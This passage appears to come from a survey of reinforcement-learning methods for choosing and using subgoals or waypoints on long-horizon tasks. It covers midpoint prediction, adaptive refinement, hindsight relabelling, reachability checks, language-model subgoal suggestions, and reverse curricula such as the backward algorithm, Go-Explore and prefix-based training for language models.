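Placing several waypoints is also harder than placing one. An agent that predicts them in order, each from the one before, can drift further off course with every prediction. The method in *Sub-Goal Trees* (Jurgenson, Avner and colleagues, 2020) instead predicts a state halfway to the goal, then a state in the middle of each half, and so on. It can predict states in different halves at the same time, so a path of eight segments takes three rounds of prediction instead of eight.

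The underlying calculation works on the same principle. Let $V_k(s,s')$ be the lowest cost of getting from $s$ to $s'$ in at most $2^k$ steps. Then

$$V_k(s,s') = \min_w \{V_{k-1}(s,w) + V_{k-1}(w,s')\}$$

Ten rounds of this cover paths of up to 1,024 steps. The formula minimises the sum of the two costs because it is meant to find the route with the lowest total cost, not the pieces that are easiest to learn. But neither half can be longer than $2^{k-1}$ steps, which prevents very uneven splits.

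Jurgenson and colleagues proved that small errors in the estimates do less damage this way. For a path of $N$ steps, the extra cost grows at most in proportion to $N \log N$, but it can grow in proportion to $N^2$ when the agent chooses one state after another. Ignoring constants, these differ by a factor of about 100 for 1,024 steps. The result applies only to deterministic systems.

They also trained a simulated robot arm with seven joints to reach around a wall. The table gives success rates in per cent.

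| Waypoints | Predicted from the middle | Predicted in order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.6 | 67.6 |
| 3 | 97.3 | 59.3 |
| 7 | 97.3 | 48.7 |

With a single waypoint, both methods predict the same thing, so the gap in the first row must come from some other difference in training. The trend is better evidence, because adding waypoints helped or did no harm when the method started in the middle, but did harm when it predicted them in order. However, the simulator placed the arm exactly at the start of each segment before testing that segment, so the arm never had to recover from ending the previous one in the wrong place. On a real robot, seven waypoints might well do worse than three.

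### Letting the distance decide

No fixed number or spacing suits every goal. Ke, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, show that if waypoints are always $k$ steps ahead, the model of the agent on a line approaches a 50% error rate as the goal gets further away. Their method, CFHRL, keeps splitting until the next target is close enough:

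1. Take the final goal as the target.
2. Estimate the cost of reaching the target from the current state. The estimate comes from a value function with a penalty of 1 per step.
3. If the cost is below a threshold, head for the target. In the mazes, the threshold is 100, which corresponds to about 140 steps because of discounting.
4. Otherwise, let a trained planner propose a waypoint on the way to the target, make that the new target and go back to step 2. The method allows at most three proposals in the mazes.
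5. After 25 steps of movement, or 100 for a humanoid robot, start again from the final goal.

For each training example, the method draws 16 states from recordings, scores them with the midpoint rule and trains the planner to imitate mainly the best ones. The waypoints don't have to be exact midpoints. If the goal is 1,000 steps away, three exact midpoints bring the target within 125 steps. If each waypoint instead leaves at most 70% of the previous distance, six are enough to get that close.

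On 11 OGBench tasks, CFHRL succeeded 37.5% of the time on average, compared with 23.2% for HIQL, whose waypoints are a fixed number of steps ahead. Four tasks account for nearly all of the difference. For a simple moving point in a giant maze, the success rate rose from 46% with HIQL to 82% with CFHRL, and from 0% to 57% with a different set of recordings. It rose from 12% to 42% for a humanoid robot in a giant maze, and from 38% to 62% for a robot arm in a scene with several objects.

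Ke and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Version | Point in a maze | Humanoid in a maze | Four-legged robot with a ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner removed | 46 | 12 | 13 |
| Always one proposal | 69 | 9 | 16 |
| Always two proposals | 37 | 2 | 0 |
| Always three proposals | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Random recorded states as waypoints | 0 | 0 | 0 |
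| Full method | 82 | 42 | 16 |

If the planner must propose three midpoints in a row, each halving the distance to the target, the target ends up an eighth of the way to the goal. That is 100 steps ahead if the goal is 800 steps away, but only five if it is 40 steps away. At five steps, errors in the estimates can make it hard to tell which direction is right. The planner's mistakes also add up with each proposal. Random waypoints, which may be nowhere near the route, gave worse results than using no waypoints.

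Varying the number of candidate states in training shows how much the midpoint rule contributes. With one candidate, there is nothing to compare, and success was 58% for the point and 12% for the humanoid. Success rose to 82% and 42% with 16 candidates and was slightly lower with 32.

CFHRL succeeded at moving one cube 23% of the time and two cubes 4% of the time, while a standard method without waypoints reached 68% and 40%. Ke and colleagues suggest that these tasks depend more on precise contact and are harder to divide into waypoints. Measuring difficulty in steps may also have contributed to the low success rates, since closing a gripper on a cube takes few steps but a lot of precision.

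### How large the region should be

A larger waypoint region is easier to reach, but the agent may arrive in places that are worse for the next subtask. The chance of completing both subtasks is

$$P(\text{reach the region}) \times P(\text{reach the goal from where the agent arrives})$$

Some invented figures show how this can favour a medium size.

| Region | Reaches the region | Reaches the goal from there | Both |
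|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Medium | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The best region size can change during training. If more practice raises the chance of reaching the small region from 0.60 to 0.90, the small region gives an overall success rate of 0.86 and becomes the best of the three. This supports starting with a large region and shrinking it later, as AutoSpec does when it trims a target.

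The size of a waypoint region also affects its effective position, because a subtask ends as soon as the agent enters the region. Suppose that any state from step 6 to step 14 of the lock counts as the waypoint. The region is centred on step 10, the best place, but the first subtask always ends at step 6, which leaves 14 steps for the second. The task then takes $2^6 + 2^{14}$ = 16,448 attempts, instead of the 2,048 needed with a waypoint at step 10 only. A designer should therefore judge a region by the edge where the agent enters.

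### Why the best set of waypoints is hard to compute

If the difficulty of every stretch is known, a program can easily find the best single waypoint for one start and one goal by trying every state and keeping the one with the lowest score. Choosing a set of waypoints for many starting states at once is much harder.

*Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai, Abel and colleagues, 2018) studies how to choose options for value iteration, a planning method that updates the value of every state in repeated sweeps. Each option leads from one particular state to another. The problem is to find the smallest set of options with which the values converge within a given number of sweeps. The paper proves that this problem is NP-hard, even in deterministic tasks, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the task.

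The proof turns a classic problem, set cover, into a planning task. In set cover, you are given overlapping groups and must find the fewest that together include every element. In the planning task, each element and each group is a state, and every element is connected to the groups that contain it. An option from a group to the goal lets all the elements in that group converge in time, so finding the fewest options means finding the fewest groups.

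There are also limits on how closely the best set can be approximated. For deterministic tasks, Jinnai and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a set larger than the best one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the task's size. They prove that a substantially better guarantee is impossible unless P = NP. For tasks with chance events, hardly any useful guarantee is possible under a similar assumption. Running their algorithm takes longer than solving the original task, so they recommend it only for judging other methods.

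These results are about worst cases in planning with a known model and ready-made options. Jinnai and colleagues point out that options that help planning may not help learning. Still, the proof helps explain why practical methods rely on rules of thumb such as bottlenecks and midpoints.

### When waypoints slow learning down

Even well-placed waypoints can make an agent perform worse. In *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) reused the four-room grid in which Sutton and colleagues had shown the benefits of hallway options. They gave the agent the four correct doorways but no finished options for reaching them, so it had to learn how to reach them while learning the whole task. The agent took far more steps per episode than one using ordinary Q-learning.

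Jong and colleagues attribute this to how the agent explored early on rather than to its changing options. A likely explanation is that the agent has no reason to prefer a single step to a trip to a doorway until it has found the goal. Each trip takes it back to a doorway, but the goal is in the far corner of a room.

In a second experiment, the agent practised with plain Q-learning for 20 episodes and then received doorway options, which it learned by replaying its saved experience. Its performance improved markedly, but an agent that replayed the same experience without creating any options improved just as much. Jong and colleagues conclude that many earlier successes with automatically discovered waypoints may have shown only the value of replay.

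*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) asked the same question about modern methods. In its four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze, push an obstacle aside or push a block to a target. Agents with waypoints did well, while ordinary agents, which had none, made almost no progress. The researchers then trained an ordinary agent on experience collected by an agent with waypoints. It did about as well as the agent with waypoints in every task except the plain maze, provided that its value targets added up the rewards of several steps (three worked best).

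Most of the benefit in these tasks therefore came from better exploration. An agent that heads toward one place for ten steps gets further than one that chooses a new direction at every step. Nachum and colleagues also used this idea to build simpler exploration methods, which let ordinary agents compete with hierarchical ones.

Later work shows that exploration explains only part of the benefit of waypoints. HIQL and SHARSA learn from fixed recordings and can't collect better data than the methods they outperform, so their advantage has to come from how they learn from the data or choose actions. Klissarov and colleagues list several possible benefits besides exploration, including identifying which decisions led to a result and reusing skills in new tasks. These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because exploration can only matter when the agent collects its own experience.

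*When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) analyses when adding fixed skills to an agent's choices helps in deterministic tasks with sparse rewards. Its theory suggests that skills help an agent explore more than they help it learn from existing experience. Skills help less when the solutions are less compressible, meaning that they have fewer repeated sequences of actions for a skill to replace. By this standard, skills are of little help in opening a combination lock with an irregular code. A waypoint in the lock still helps, because it confirms that the agent's first ten actions were right, which a skill does not do.

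## Choosing waypoints when no attempt has succeeded

Methods that compute waypoints from successful trajectories can't help an agent that never succeeds, as AutoSpec's failure with LSTS showed. But such an agent still has a record of the places it reached, and outside knowledge about the task can supply some of the information missing from that record.

### Learning from failed attempts

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced hindsight relabelling, a way to learn from failed attempts. If the agent in the nine-room building sets out for the north-east room but ends up in the south-east room, the algorithm stores a copy of the attempt with the south-east room as the goal and recalculates the rewards so that the last step counts as a success. A goal-conditioned policy can learn from this copy how to leave the start room by the east door, which it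 must also do to reach the real goal.

The replacement goal can also be a state the attempt passed through before it ended. According to *ACDER* (2020), replacing each step's goal with a random state from later in the same attempt worked best, with four or eight relabelled copies of each step. With four copies, 80% of the training data has a replacement goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues used the method to train a robot arm to push, slide and pick up objects, rewarding it only for completing the task. The method did better with these sparse rewards than with rewards for getting closer to the goal.

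The replacement goals get harder as training goes on. At first they are places a random policy can reach. Later, as *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) explains, they are increasingly likely to be near the real goal. This progression can stall on a long task, where random exploration almost never reaches the goal. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the agent then learns only from failures.

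Relabelling turns an attempt that ended in the dead-end room into an example of how to reach that room. From such examples, the agent learns a policy for reaching many nearby places and estimates how far away they are. It also doesn't learn from relabelling which intermediate state to aim for, so other methods use the policy and the distance estimates to choose waypoints.

### Searching a graph of visited states

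Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, turn the distance estimates into a map. The replay buffer is the agent's store of past experience. The method works as follows:

1. Train a goal-conditioned value function with a penalty of 1 per step, so that it estimates the number of steps between any two states.
2. Take a sample of states from the replay buffer as the vertices of a graph.
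3. Connect two states if the estimated distance between them is short.
4. Find the shortest path from the current state to the goal, and use the states along it as waypoints.

The search can build a route from parts of different attempts. For example, if the agent once went from the start to the centre room, and another time wandered from the centre room to the north room, the search can join the two stretches. Every waypoint is a state that the agent has visited.

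The typical bad waypoint in such a graph lies on a shortcut that doesn't exist. In the nine-room building, the north wall of the dead-end room is 35 steps from the start, and the goal is just behind that wall. If the network wrongly estimates the remaining distance at 3 steps, the search chooses this 38-step route over the real one, which takes 40.

Even rare errors like this can do damage. A graph of 1,000 states has 999,000 ordered pairs, so if the estimate is far too short for one pair in 10,000, there are about 100 false shortcuts, and a search for the shortest path will tend to find them. One precaution is to train several distance estimators and use the longest estimate for each pair, since the estimators are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

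The graph also can't contain waypoints in parts of the building where the agent has never been. One way to extend the covered area is Go-Explore, which returns to promising visited states and explores from there. Zhang notes that such graphs are difficult to build and search in continuous spaces with many dimensions.

### Generating waypoints with LEAP

Instead of picking waypoints from memory, a program can generate them. LEAP, the method of Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2019), in *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, relies on a value function $V(s, g, t)$ that estimates how far from $g$ the agent will be if it spends $t$ steps trying to get there. The value is zero if the agent arrives and negative otherwise. To plan a route with $K$ waypoints, LEAP looks for the $w_1, \dots, w_K$ that minimise the largest shortfall on any stretch:

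$$\max\{|V(s,w_1,t_1)|,\; |V(w_1,w_2,t_2)|,\; \dots,\; |V(w_K,g,t_{K+1})|\}$$

Like the midpoint rule, this judges a plan by its worst stretch. Nasiriany and colleagues found that it worked better than minimising the sum.

When the agent's observations are camera images, each waypoint is also an image, and three small images contain more than 10,000 numbers. Almost all combinations of these numbers are visual noise. LEAP therefore trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. It then searches over codes, penalizing those that a real image would be unlikely to produce. The search draws many random sets of codes, keeps the best ones, and draws new sets near those.

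In one test, a simulated robot arm had to push a puck to one place and then move its hand to another. LEAP planned three waypoints, 25 steps apart, which showed the hand near the puck, the start of the push and the end of the push. After 400,000 steps of training, LEAP left the puck less than 10 cm from its target, while the next best method needed five times as much experience. In another task, a four-legged robot had to get around a long wall, which meant moving away from the goal at first. LEAP managed this with 11 waypoints, but none of the other methods, including hindsight relabelling, did.

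These results don't show that LEAP can explore, because the training attempts had random starting states and goals. The agent could therefore practise in many parts of the environment without having to find them first. Nasiriany and colleagues say they largely left exploration aside.

They also tried searching over the images directly, but the resulting waypoints scored well while showing scenes that could not exist in the environment. A value function scores even images unlike any it has trained on, so a search for the best score can select impossible ones.

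### Waypoints that the agent cannot reach

Searching over compressed codes makes impossible waypoints rarer but does not rule them out. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studied such waypoints in a grid game where the agent has to find a sword and a shield, avoid lava and then defeat a monster. A trained network proposed complete game states as waypoints. About 3% of its proposals were states that can never occur, such as one with no agent in it. Another 5% or so were possible states that the agent could no longer reach. For example, the agent can't put the sword down, so after picking it up, the agent can't return to any state in which it doesn't have the sword.

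The agent may pursue these waypoints anyway because its distance estimates are wrong. If it learns distances by relabelling each attempt with later states from the same attempt, it trains only on targets it reached, so it has no examples of unreachable ones.

How much harm an impossible waypoint does depends on how the agent plans. Skipper, a planner that Zhao and colleagues tested, considers a whole graph of proposed states and can often avoid an impossible one. LEAP commits to a single chain of waypoints, so one impossible waypoint makes the whole plan useless. If 8% of waypoints are impossible and LEAP picked them at random, 22% of chains with three waypoints and 60% of chains with 11 would contain at least one. The real figures could be higher, because an impossible waypoint can make a plan look shorter than any real route. LEAP failed so often on the 12-by-12 version of the game that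 Zhao and colleagues studied it on an 8-by-8 version instead.

Their remedy is a separate network, the evaluator, which estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a proposed target. After each step from $s$ to $s'$, it updates its estimate for target $g$:

$$D(s,g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s',g)$$

$D(s',g)$ is 0 if $s'$ satisfies the target, and infinite if the attempt ends at $s'$ without reaching it. If the agent can't reach a target, $D$ is never 0 in any state it visits, so the estimate keeps rising with training. The evaluator outputs a probability for each number of steps up to a maximum. Adding the probabilities up to a given number of steps gives the probability of arriving within that time, and the planner can reject a target if that probability is too low.

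The evaluator needs examples of unreachable targets, so Zhao and colleagues mixed three kinds of training data:

- Half of the targets came from the same attempt, which teaches the evaluator about short distances.
- A quarter came from other attempts at the same task. If the agent picked up the sword first in one attempt and the shield first in another, the evaluator can learn that there is no way from "sword only" to "shield only".
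- A quarter came from the network that proposes waypoints, so the evaluator also trained on states that can't exist.

Zhao and colleagues trained agents on 50 layouts of the game and tested them on new ones. With the evaluator, Skipper estimated distances to both kinds of impossible target much more accurately. It also pursued such targets less often and succeeded more often on the new layouts. LEAP also improved. The researchers measured these gains on small grids where they could calculate the true distances. They also connected the evaluator to DreamerV2, an agent that learns from images, but lacked the computing power to report results.

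Training for this check requires examples about remote or impossible targets, each of which replaces an example about a nearby one. When the planner rejects a waypoint, it also has to generate another or fall back on random exploration. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, concludes that most planning agents blindly trust the targets they generate.

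A waypoint can pass the reachability check and still be useless. A dead-end room, for example, is easy to reach, so the evaluator would accept it. Zhao and colleagues also proved that a region counts as unreachable only if every state in it is unreachable, so a mostly unreachable region would also pass. To catch a dead end, the planner has to also check whether the goal is reachable from the waypoint.

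### When value errors point the wrong way

Even if every proposed waypoint is real and reachable, the agent still has to choose one that brings it closer to the goal. Many methods use a learned value function to choose, but, as Zhang points out, the errors that make long tasks hard to learn in one piece then also affect the choice.

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, measured this problem in HIQL, which learns from recordings. HIQL trains its high-level policy to imitate the recorded state $k$ steps ahead, and gives each example a weight of

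$$\exp\bigl(\beta\,[V(s_{t+k},g) - V(s_t,g)]\bigr)$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights differ. If the later state has a higher value, it was presumably a step in the right direction, and the example counts for more. With $\beta = 1$, a difference of 0.5 gives a weight of 1.65, and a difference of −0.5 gives 0.61. If an error reverses the sign, the policy learns more from waypoints that lead away from the goal than from those that lead towards it.

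To test whether bad waypoints caused HIQL's failures, Ahn and colleagues replaced its high-level policy with an oracle that always chose the next cell on the shortest path as the waypoint. HIQL had succeeded less than 20% of the time in many of the eight mazes, but with the oracle it succeeded about 90% of the time. The oracle probably helped so much because HIQL's low-level policy trains on nearby targets, 25 to 100 steps away. Zhou and colleagues had found that good waypoints do little for a policy trained mainly on distant goals.

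Ahn and colleagues then checked the value function along near-optimal routes of 250 to 2,000 steps. The values should rise all the way to the goal. They did near the goal, but further away they often rose and fell.

Their remedy, OTA, learns the high-level values in jumps of $n$ recorded steps. The usual target for $V(s_t, g)$ is $-1 + \gamma V(s_{t+1}, g)$. OTA uses

$$-1 + \gamma V(s_{t+n}, g)$$

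so a jump of $n$ steps costs the same as a single step did before. With $n = 20$, a route of 2,000 steps becomes a chain of 100 estimates. The low-level policy keeps its ordinary value function.

The table compares the two methods. "Correct order" is how often, along a good route, the state $k$ steps later had a higher value than the current state. All figures are percentages.

| Robot and maze | HIQL: success | OTA: success | HIQL: correct order | OTA: correct order |
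|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, large | 4 | 75 | 75 | 97 |
| Four-legged, giant | 2 | 37 | 91 | 94 |
| Humanoid, large | 12 | 57 | 76 | 89 |
| Humanoid, giant | 28 | 79 | 71 | 94 |

In three of the four mazes, the ordering and the success rate both improved greatly. In the giant maze for the four-legged robot, success rose from 2% to 37% although the ordering hardly changed, so this measure doesn't capture everything that affects success. The jumps themselves were important. When Ahn and colleagues only adjusted HIQL's discount factor to give distant goals more weight, success fell in three of the mazes and rose to just 22% in the other.

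With a different set of recordings for the humanoid in the giant maze, OTA raised success from 12% to 92%. For a robot arm that worked from camera images, success rose only from 59% to 65% with two cubes and from 50% to 54% in a scene with several objects. These tasks are shorter, so OTA probably had less error to remove. Very large jumps made the ordering worse again.

### Ranking subgoals by their effect on the goal

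In some tasks, the useful waypoints are things to obtain. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, use the example of a craftsman who needs wood and stone to make a pickaxe and gets a reward only for the pickaxe. Their method, HRC, finds out by experiment which items are needed for which others:

1. Learn to obtain the items that require nothing else, here wood and stone.
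2. Choose one of these items and add it to a test set.
3. Collect the items in the test set, act at random, and record what becomes possible.
4. Learn to obtain any newly available items, and go back to step 2.

Stone alone doesn't lead to a pickaxe. The agent discovers the connection only once wood is in the test set too.

With many items, the order of the tests matters. HRC can choose the item with the largest estimated causal effect on the goal,

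$$E[X_{\text{goal}} \mid do(X_i = 1)] - E[X_{\text{goal}} \mid do(X_i = 0)]$$

which is the difference in the chance of reaching the goal between having item $i$ and being kept without it. For items whose dependencies form a tree, Khorasani and colleagues proved that the cost of training grows at least with $n^2$ for a random order and at most with $\log^2 n$ for a targeted one, where $n$ is the number of items. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 compared with about 21 for 100 items.

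This calculation assumes that the agent identifies the dependencies correctly and that the estimated effect is never zero for an item that leads to the goal. Data without a single success probably cannot show what causes success, so the calculation only partly solves the original problem. HRC can still make progress without a good ranking, because each new item gives it more to experiment with.

The typical bad waypoint is an item that the agent mistakes for a prerequisite and spends time learning to obtain. In a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft, HRC's estimated graph contained an average of 6.3 false connections, compared with 15.6 for an earlier method, but it missed 6.0 real connections, compared with 4.2. HRC also learned the game faster than the other methods tested, including hindsight relabelling. However, someone has to tell HRC which items exist, and its theory assumes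 that the agent never loses an item it has obtained.

### Asking a language model

A language model can often predict that a locked door needs a key before the agent has tried anything. *MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) uses such predictions sparingly. Before training, a language model proposes subgoals and short action sequences based on the task description, and MIRA stores them in a graph. During training, the agent adds its own best attempts to the graph, and MIRA removes unused entries. MIRA queries the language model again only when the stored entries have not helped for several attempts in a row.

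MIRA doesn't require the agent to reach the proposed subgoals. It calculates a bonus $U$ for behaviour that resembles a stored sequence:

$$U = \text{confidence} \times \text{estimated reward} \times \text{relevance to the goal} \times \text{similarity}$$

It then adds the bonus to the advantage $A$, the usual estimate of how much better an action is than the average action in that state:

$$\tilde{A} = \eta A + \xi U$$

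Early in training, $A$ is close to zero for almost every action because the agent has hardly ever received a reward, so the bonus guides most of its learning. The weight $\xi$ then falls towards zero and $\eta$ rises to 1. A misleading suggestion can therefore slow the agent down, but it shouldn't affect what the agent finally learns.

In one test, the agent had to find a key and open a door in a grid world with distracting objects. MIRA used about 30 queries to OpenAI's o4-mini and reached about the same final return as LLM4Teach, which used more than 500. LLM4Teach improved faster at first. LLM-RS, in which the language model writes reward code, used more than 50 queries and levelled off at a lower return. The language model could also solve this task by itself when given the whole grid, so the test shows how to train an agent with few queries on a task the language model can already solve.

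In the first of two experiments on bad advice, Nourzad and Joe-Wong built the stored graph with different language models. Gemma 3's advice was to check the door after every pickup, which wasted many steps, and the agent did poorly. Claude Sonnet 4's advice was to explore cautiously, which slowed progress. Each suggestion was feasible and even sensible on its own, so a check for unreachable waypoints would not have caught it.

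The second experiment replaced o4-mini with Gemini 2.5 Pro late in training and turned off the filter that discards low-confidence answers. The agent learned more slowly, but its final return was only slightly lower. By the time of the switch, it had plenty of its own experience, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of bad advice at the start, when the agent has nothing else to rely on.

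All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. But a sensible list of subgoals can still fail, as it did with GPT-6 Astra's open drawer, and an agent that had to complete every subgoal in order would get stuck there. MIRA's agent could ignore the suggestion and look for another way.

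## Starting practice at points along a successful trajectory

An agent can also start practice from a waypoint. An experimenter who has recorded one successful run through the 20-step combination lock can place the agent just before the last step. A guess there is right half the time, so the first success takes two attempts on average. Once the agent has learned that step, it starts one step earlier, and so on back to the beginning. The 20 stages take 40 attempts on average, compared with 1,048,576 for an agent that always starts at the first step.

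Every attempt continues toward the task's final goal, so the experimenter doesn't have to write a reward for reaching a waypoint or decide when a subtask is over. A single policy learns the whole task, so there is no hand-off between policies. The experimenter does need a successful run and a way to start the agent at a chosen point along it.

### The backward algorithm

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, turned this idea into an algorithm that adjusts the start automatically:

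1. Record one successful run and save the full state at every time step. Set the start time $\tau$ near the end of the run.
2. Let many copies of the agent play on from states at or just before $\tau$.
3. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement-learning method, using only the agent's own actions.
4. Calculate the share of attempts that scored at least as many points as the recorded run did from the same place onwards.
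5. If that share is at least 20%, move $\tau$ back by a fixed number of steps.
6. Repeat from step 2 until $\tau$ reaches the beginning of the task.

The threshold keeps the success rate away from zero. If the agent succeeds with probability $P$ from the old start, and gets from the new start to the old one with probability $q$, then its success rate from the new start is roughly

$$P_{\text{new}} \approx q \times P$$

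In the lock, moving the start back one step when the success rate reaches the 20% threshold lowers the rate to ½ × 20% = 10%, which is plenty to learn from. Moving it back five steps at once lowers the rate to 20% / 32, or about 0.6%. Each move therefore has to be small, and the start stays where it is until the success rate recovers.

Salimans and Chen tested the algorithm on a "blind cliff walk", which works like the combination lock. With $N$ states to learn and up to $N$ actions per attempt, the total number of actions should grow with $N^2$ instead of $2^N$. Their measurements matched this.

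### Growing starts outward from the goal

A year earlier, *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) described a similar method that doesn't need a recorded run. It needs only one state in which the task is complete, such as a key already turned in its lock. The method takes 50 random actions from there, saves the states it passes through, and trains the agent to get back to the goal from a sample of them. It then keeps the starts from which the agent succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time, and takes more random actions from those. A third of the starts in each round come from earlier rounds, so that the agent doesn't forget how to reach the goal from them.

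Florensa and colleagues tried this on two mazes and two tasks for a simulated robot arm. When the arm practised from starting positions all over the workspace, it put a ring on a peg about 10% of the time and inserted a key about 2% of the time, and it succeeded only from positions very close to the goal. With the reverse curriculum, it learned to succeed from a wide range of distant positions.

The method assumes that random actions can lead from the goal to the ordinary starting states and back again. If the nine-room building had a one-way door into the goal room, the random walk could never leave that room, so the starts would never spread beyond it. A recorded run avoids this problem because it contains states on both sides of the door. Similarly, *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) notes that a demonstration passes through hard-to-reach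 states that random actions are unlikely to find.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player collects keys and treasure in a series of rooms full of traps. According to Salimans and Chen, random play earns a reward about once every half a million steps. They recorded a single run of about 15 minutes that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind the game after a mistake. After 50 billion frames of practice, their agent scored 74,500. The best earlier result they list was 41,098.

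The agent departed from the recording by picking up extra diamonds and using a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen hadn't known about. It could do this because the algorithm rewards it for scoring points, not for matching the recording.

However, the policy was fragile. Its average score fell to about 10,000 under "sticky actions", a standard robustness test in which the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. The algorithm also worked much worse on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so Salimans and Chen could not check how consistent the result was.

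### Go-Explore

The backward algorithm needs a successful run to start from. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) introduced in *First return, then explore*, finds one by itself. It keeps an archive of the states it has visited and the best known way to reach each one. It picks a promising state, restores the simulator to that state, takes random actions and adds any new states to the archive. To keep the archive small, it treats game frames that look alike at low resolution as the same state.

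Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to prevent two failures. An agent exploring in the ordinary way can lose track of a promising area after moving on to another. It can also fail to get back there, because the random actions it takes to explore disrupt its return. With Go-Explore, the agent first returns to a promising area and only then starts to act at random.

The runs Go-Explore finds are fixed sequences of actions, which fail as soon as something unexpected happens. In a second phase, it therefore uses them as demonstrations for a version of the backward algorithm, with sticky actions switched on during training. The resulting policies beat the average human score on all 11 of the hard Atari games tested. With sticky actions, they scored 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,954 on Pitfall, where earlier methods had scored nothing under the same rules. Training with sticky actions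 probably explains part of the improvement over Salimans and Chen's agent, as does the use of ten demonstrations per game instead of one.

The same approach taught a simulated robot arm to put an object on a shelf, which in some cases was behind a latched door. The arm succeeded in 99% of trials, whereas a standard algorithm received no reward in a billion frames.

### Jump-Start RL

The backward algorithm restores saved states, as does Go-Explore in these experiments. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a second policy, the guide, to take the agent to the starting point. The guide acts for the first $h$ steps of each attempt, and the learning policy for the rest. When the two together do well enough, $h$ gets smaller. The guide can come from imitation, earlier training or a hand-written script, as long as it is better than random.

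For a simplified version of the method, Uchendu and colleagues proved that the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most the order of

$$\frac{C\,H^{5/2}\,S^{1/2}\,A}{T^{1/2}}$$

where $H$ is the horizon, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the amount of experience. The experience needed therefore grows as a power of the horizon, while simple random exploration can need exponentially more as the horizon grows. The constant $C$ measures how well the guide covers the task. It is the largest ratio, over all states and time steps, between how often the best policy visits a state and how often the guide does. The guide may choose bad actions, but it has to reach the right places.

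In one experiment, a simulated arm learned from camera images to lift any object off a table. With 20 demonstrations, plain imitation succeeded 19% of the time, the best competing method 33%, and an agent with an imitation-trained guide 91%. With 20,000 demonstrations, all the methods succeeded between 92% and 95% of the time, so the guide helped mainly when demonstrations were scarce.

Uchendu and colleagues also tested whether the start has to move back gradually. In one version, they chose the hand-over point at random for every attempt. On the grasping tasks, this version learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good as the gradual one. The table gives average scores for a four-legged robot in three mazes, where every method began with the same 100,000 recorded steps.

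| Maze | No guide | Random hand-over | Gradually earlier hand-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 74 | 92 | 94 |
| Medium | 33 | 56 | 87 |
| Large | 3 | 18 | 36 |

The order of starting points seems to matter more in the two larger mazes, although the results varied a lot between runs. This would make sense, because a random start is less likely to be close to the goal on a longer task. If an untrained agent can learn only from the last five steps, a quarter of random starts are useful in a 20-step lock, but only one in 200 in a 1,000-step lock. This difference would also explain why Salimans and Chen found the gradual order vital on a 15-minute game.

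### Language models and groups of eight

The same difficulty arises when a language model solves a maths problem step by step. The state is the problem plus the text written so far, and the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. To restore a state, the trainer only has to give the model the first part of a correct solution, called a prefix. The model then writes the rest.

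Many of these models train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same problem and compares them. In the simplest form, the advantage of answer $i$ in a group of $n$ is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

If one of eight answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

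Suppose the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains a success is $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.8%, so it takes about 125 groups on average to get one. If a prefix raises the success rate to 0.3, the chance is $1 - 0.7^8$, or about 94%. Too much help also wastes attempts. At a success rate of 0.9, all eight answers are correct in 43% of groups, and the advantages in those groups are zero, as they are when all eight answers are wrong.

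Groups with no successful attempt are common in practice. In *BREAD*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a small model failed all eight attempts on nearly half the problems in a batch.

### Choosing the length of the prefix

*Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents R3, a method that takes five or six starting points from each correct solution, at line breaks where possible. Xi and colleagues first moved the starting point earlier in stages, but performance dropped sharply whenever a new stage began. They then mixed all the starting points throughout training. On eight tests of mathematics, logic and reading, Llama2-7B averaged 65.6% with the mixture, 62.8% with stages and 61.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

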